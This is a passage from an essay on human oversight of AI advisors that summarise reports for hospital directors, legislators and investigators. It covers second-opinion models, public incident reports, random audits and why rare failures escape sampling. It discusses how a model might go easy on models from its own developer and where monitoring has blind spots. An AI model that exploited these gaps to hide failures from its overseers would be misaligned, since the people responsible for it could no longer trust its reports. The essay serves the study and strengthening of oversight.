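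A second advisor is useful mainly if it draws on different data. Two companies' models searching the same named categories would both miss the patients' letters. Using another company's model might still help with bias, since a model could judge others from the same developer too generously. Hall and Thompson list this as an open question they are starting to study. Separate data is expensive to collect, and in METR's case the company under investigation held nearly all the data.

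People outside an institution can supply facts that none of its internal systems contain, as Abdulmutallab's father did when he warned the American embassy. But a warning helps only if someone connects it with what the institution already has, which the agencies failed to do. The two AI laws have a similar weakness. Officials must review developers' reports of critical safety incidents but may choose whether to review reports from the public. They have good reason to want that choice, since anyone can send in a report and many will be mistaken. Officials could read a random sample of the public's reports to check whether they were ignoring anything important, which would take less time than reading them all.

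People affected by a category can sometimes see that it is wrong before anyone else does. A patient who learned that the hospital had recorded a dropped call as a medication problem could easily correct it. Some Los Angeles police stopped circulating bulletins about people on their list, apparently because residents objected, so challenges can change what an institution does. But people can only contest a record they know about, and someone missing from the database may never find out. Some people will also stand to gain from changing an accurate record. A hospital department could ask for its mistakes to go under somebody else's heading, so someone independent has to decide whether a record should change.

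These safeguards also draw on the same staff time. A director with one free afternoon a month should probably spend half of it reading reports filed under "other" and half reading randomly chosen reports, since each set covers some of what the other misses. An AI advisor that saves ten hours of reading leaves time for this only if the institution does not use all ten hours to cut staff.

### Whether someone else can do an overseer's looking

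Critics can argue that an overseer who cannot check an advisor's categories has only nominal oversight. A hospital director who receives a summary of falls and infections can question it before signing, but will ask only about falls and infections. Asking the advisor whether it has left anything out may not help, because it will search using the same categories. On this view, giving a person the final decision can even do harm, because others will assume that the person has checked the advisor's work.

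The opposing view is that oversight has always depended on other people. A health minister relies on others to count deaths, and before AI, a hospital director relied on clerks and junior managers to choose which of the 1,000 reports to pass on. Those staff were often less consistent than software, and they had careers to protect. An AI advisor is also easier to test than a junior manager, because an auditor can run it again on the same records, change the question slightly and see what it leaves out.

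The second position is more convincing for problems that are fairly common. If a problem appears in a share p of records, an auditor who reads n of them at random will miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the auditor needs to read about 3/p records. That is 75 records for the telephones, 3,000 for a problem in one report out of 1,000, and three million for a problem in one out of a million, which is too many to audit in practice.

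The worst failures of AI systems may be rare, and some would matter even if they happened only once. Auditors can plant test cases to see whether an advisor finds them, but only for problems they have already imagined. They can also use AI to read everything, but AI auditors raise false alarms and share blind spots. Auditing can therefore make an advisor trustworthy about most of what goes wrong in a hospital, but much less so about an unfamiliar event in one transcript among millions.

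An overseer is only a figurehead unless someone working for them can choose records without the advisor's help, read them in their original form and add a category when something doesn't fit. The overseer doesn't need to understand every category. The METR investigators could do some of this because they could go back to the transcripts, but a legislator can't do it with only an annual summary of anonymised incidents, as both states' laws provide.
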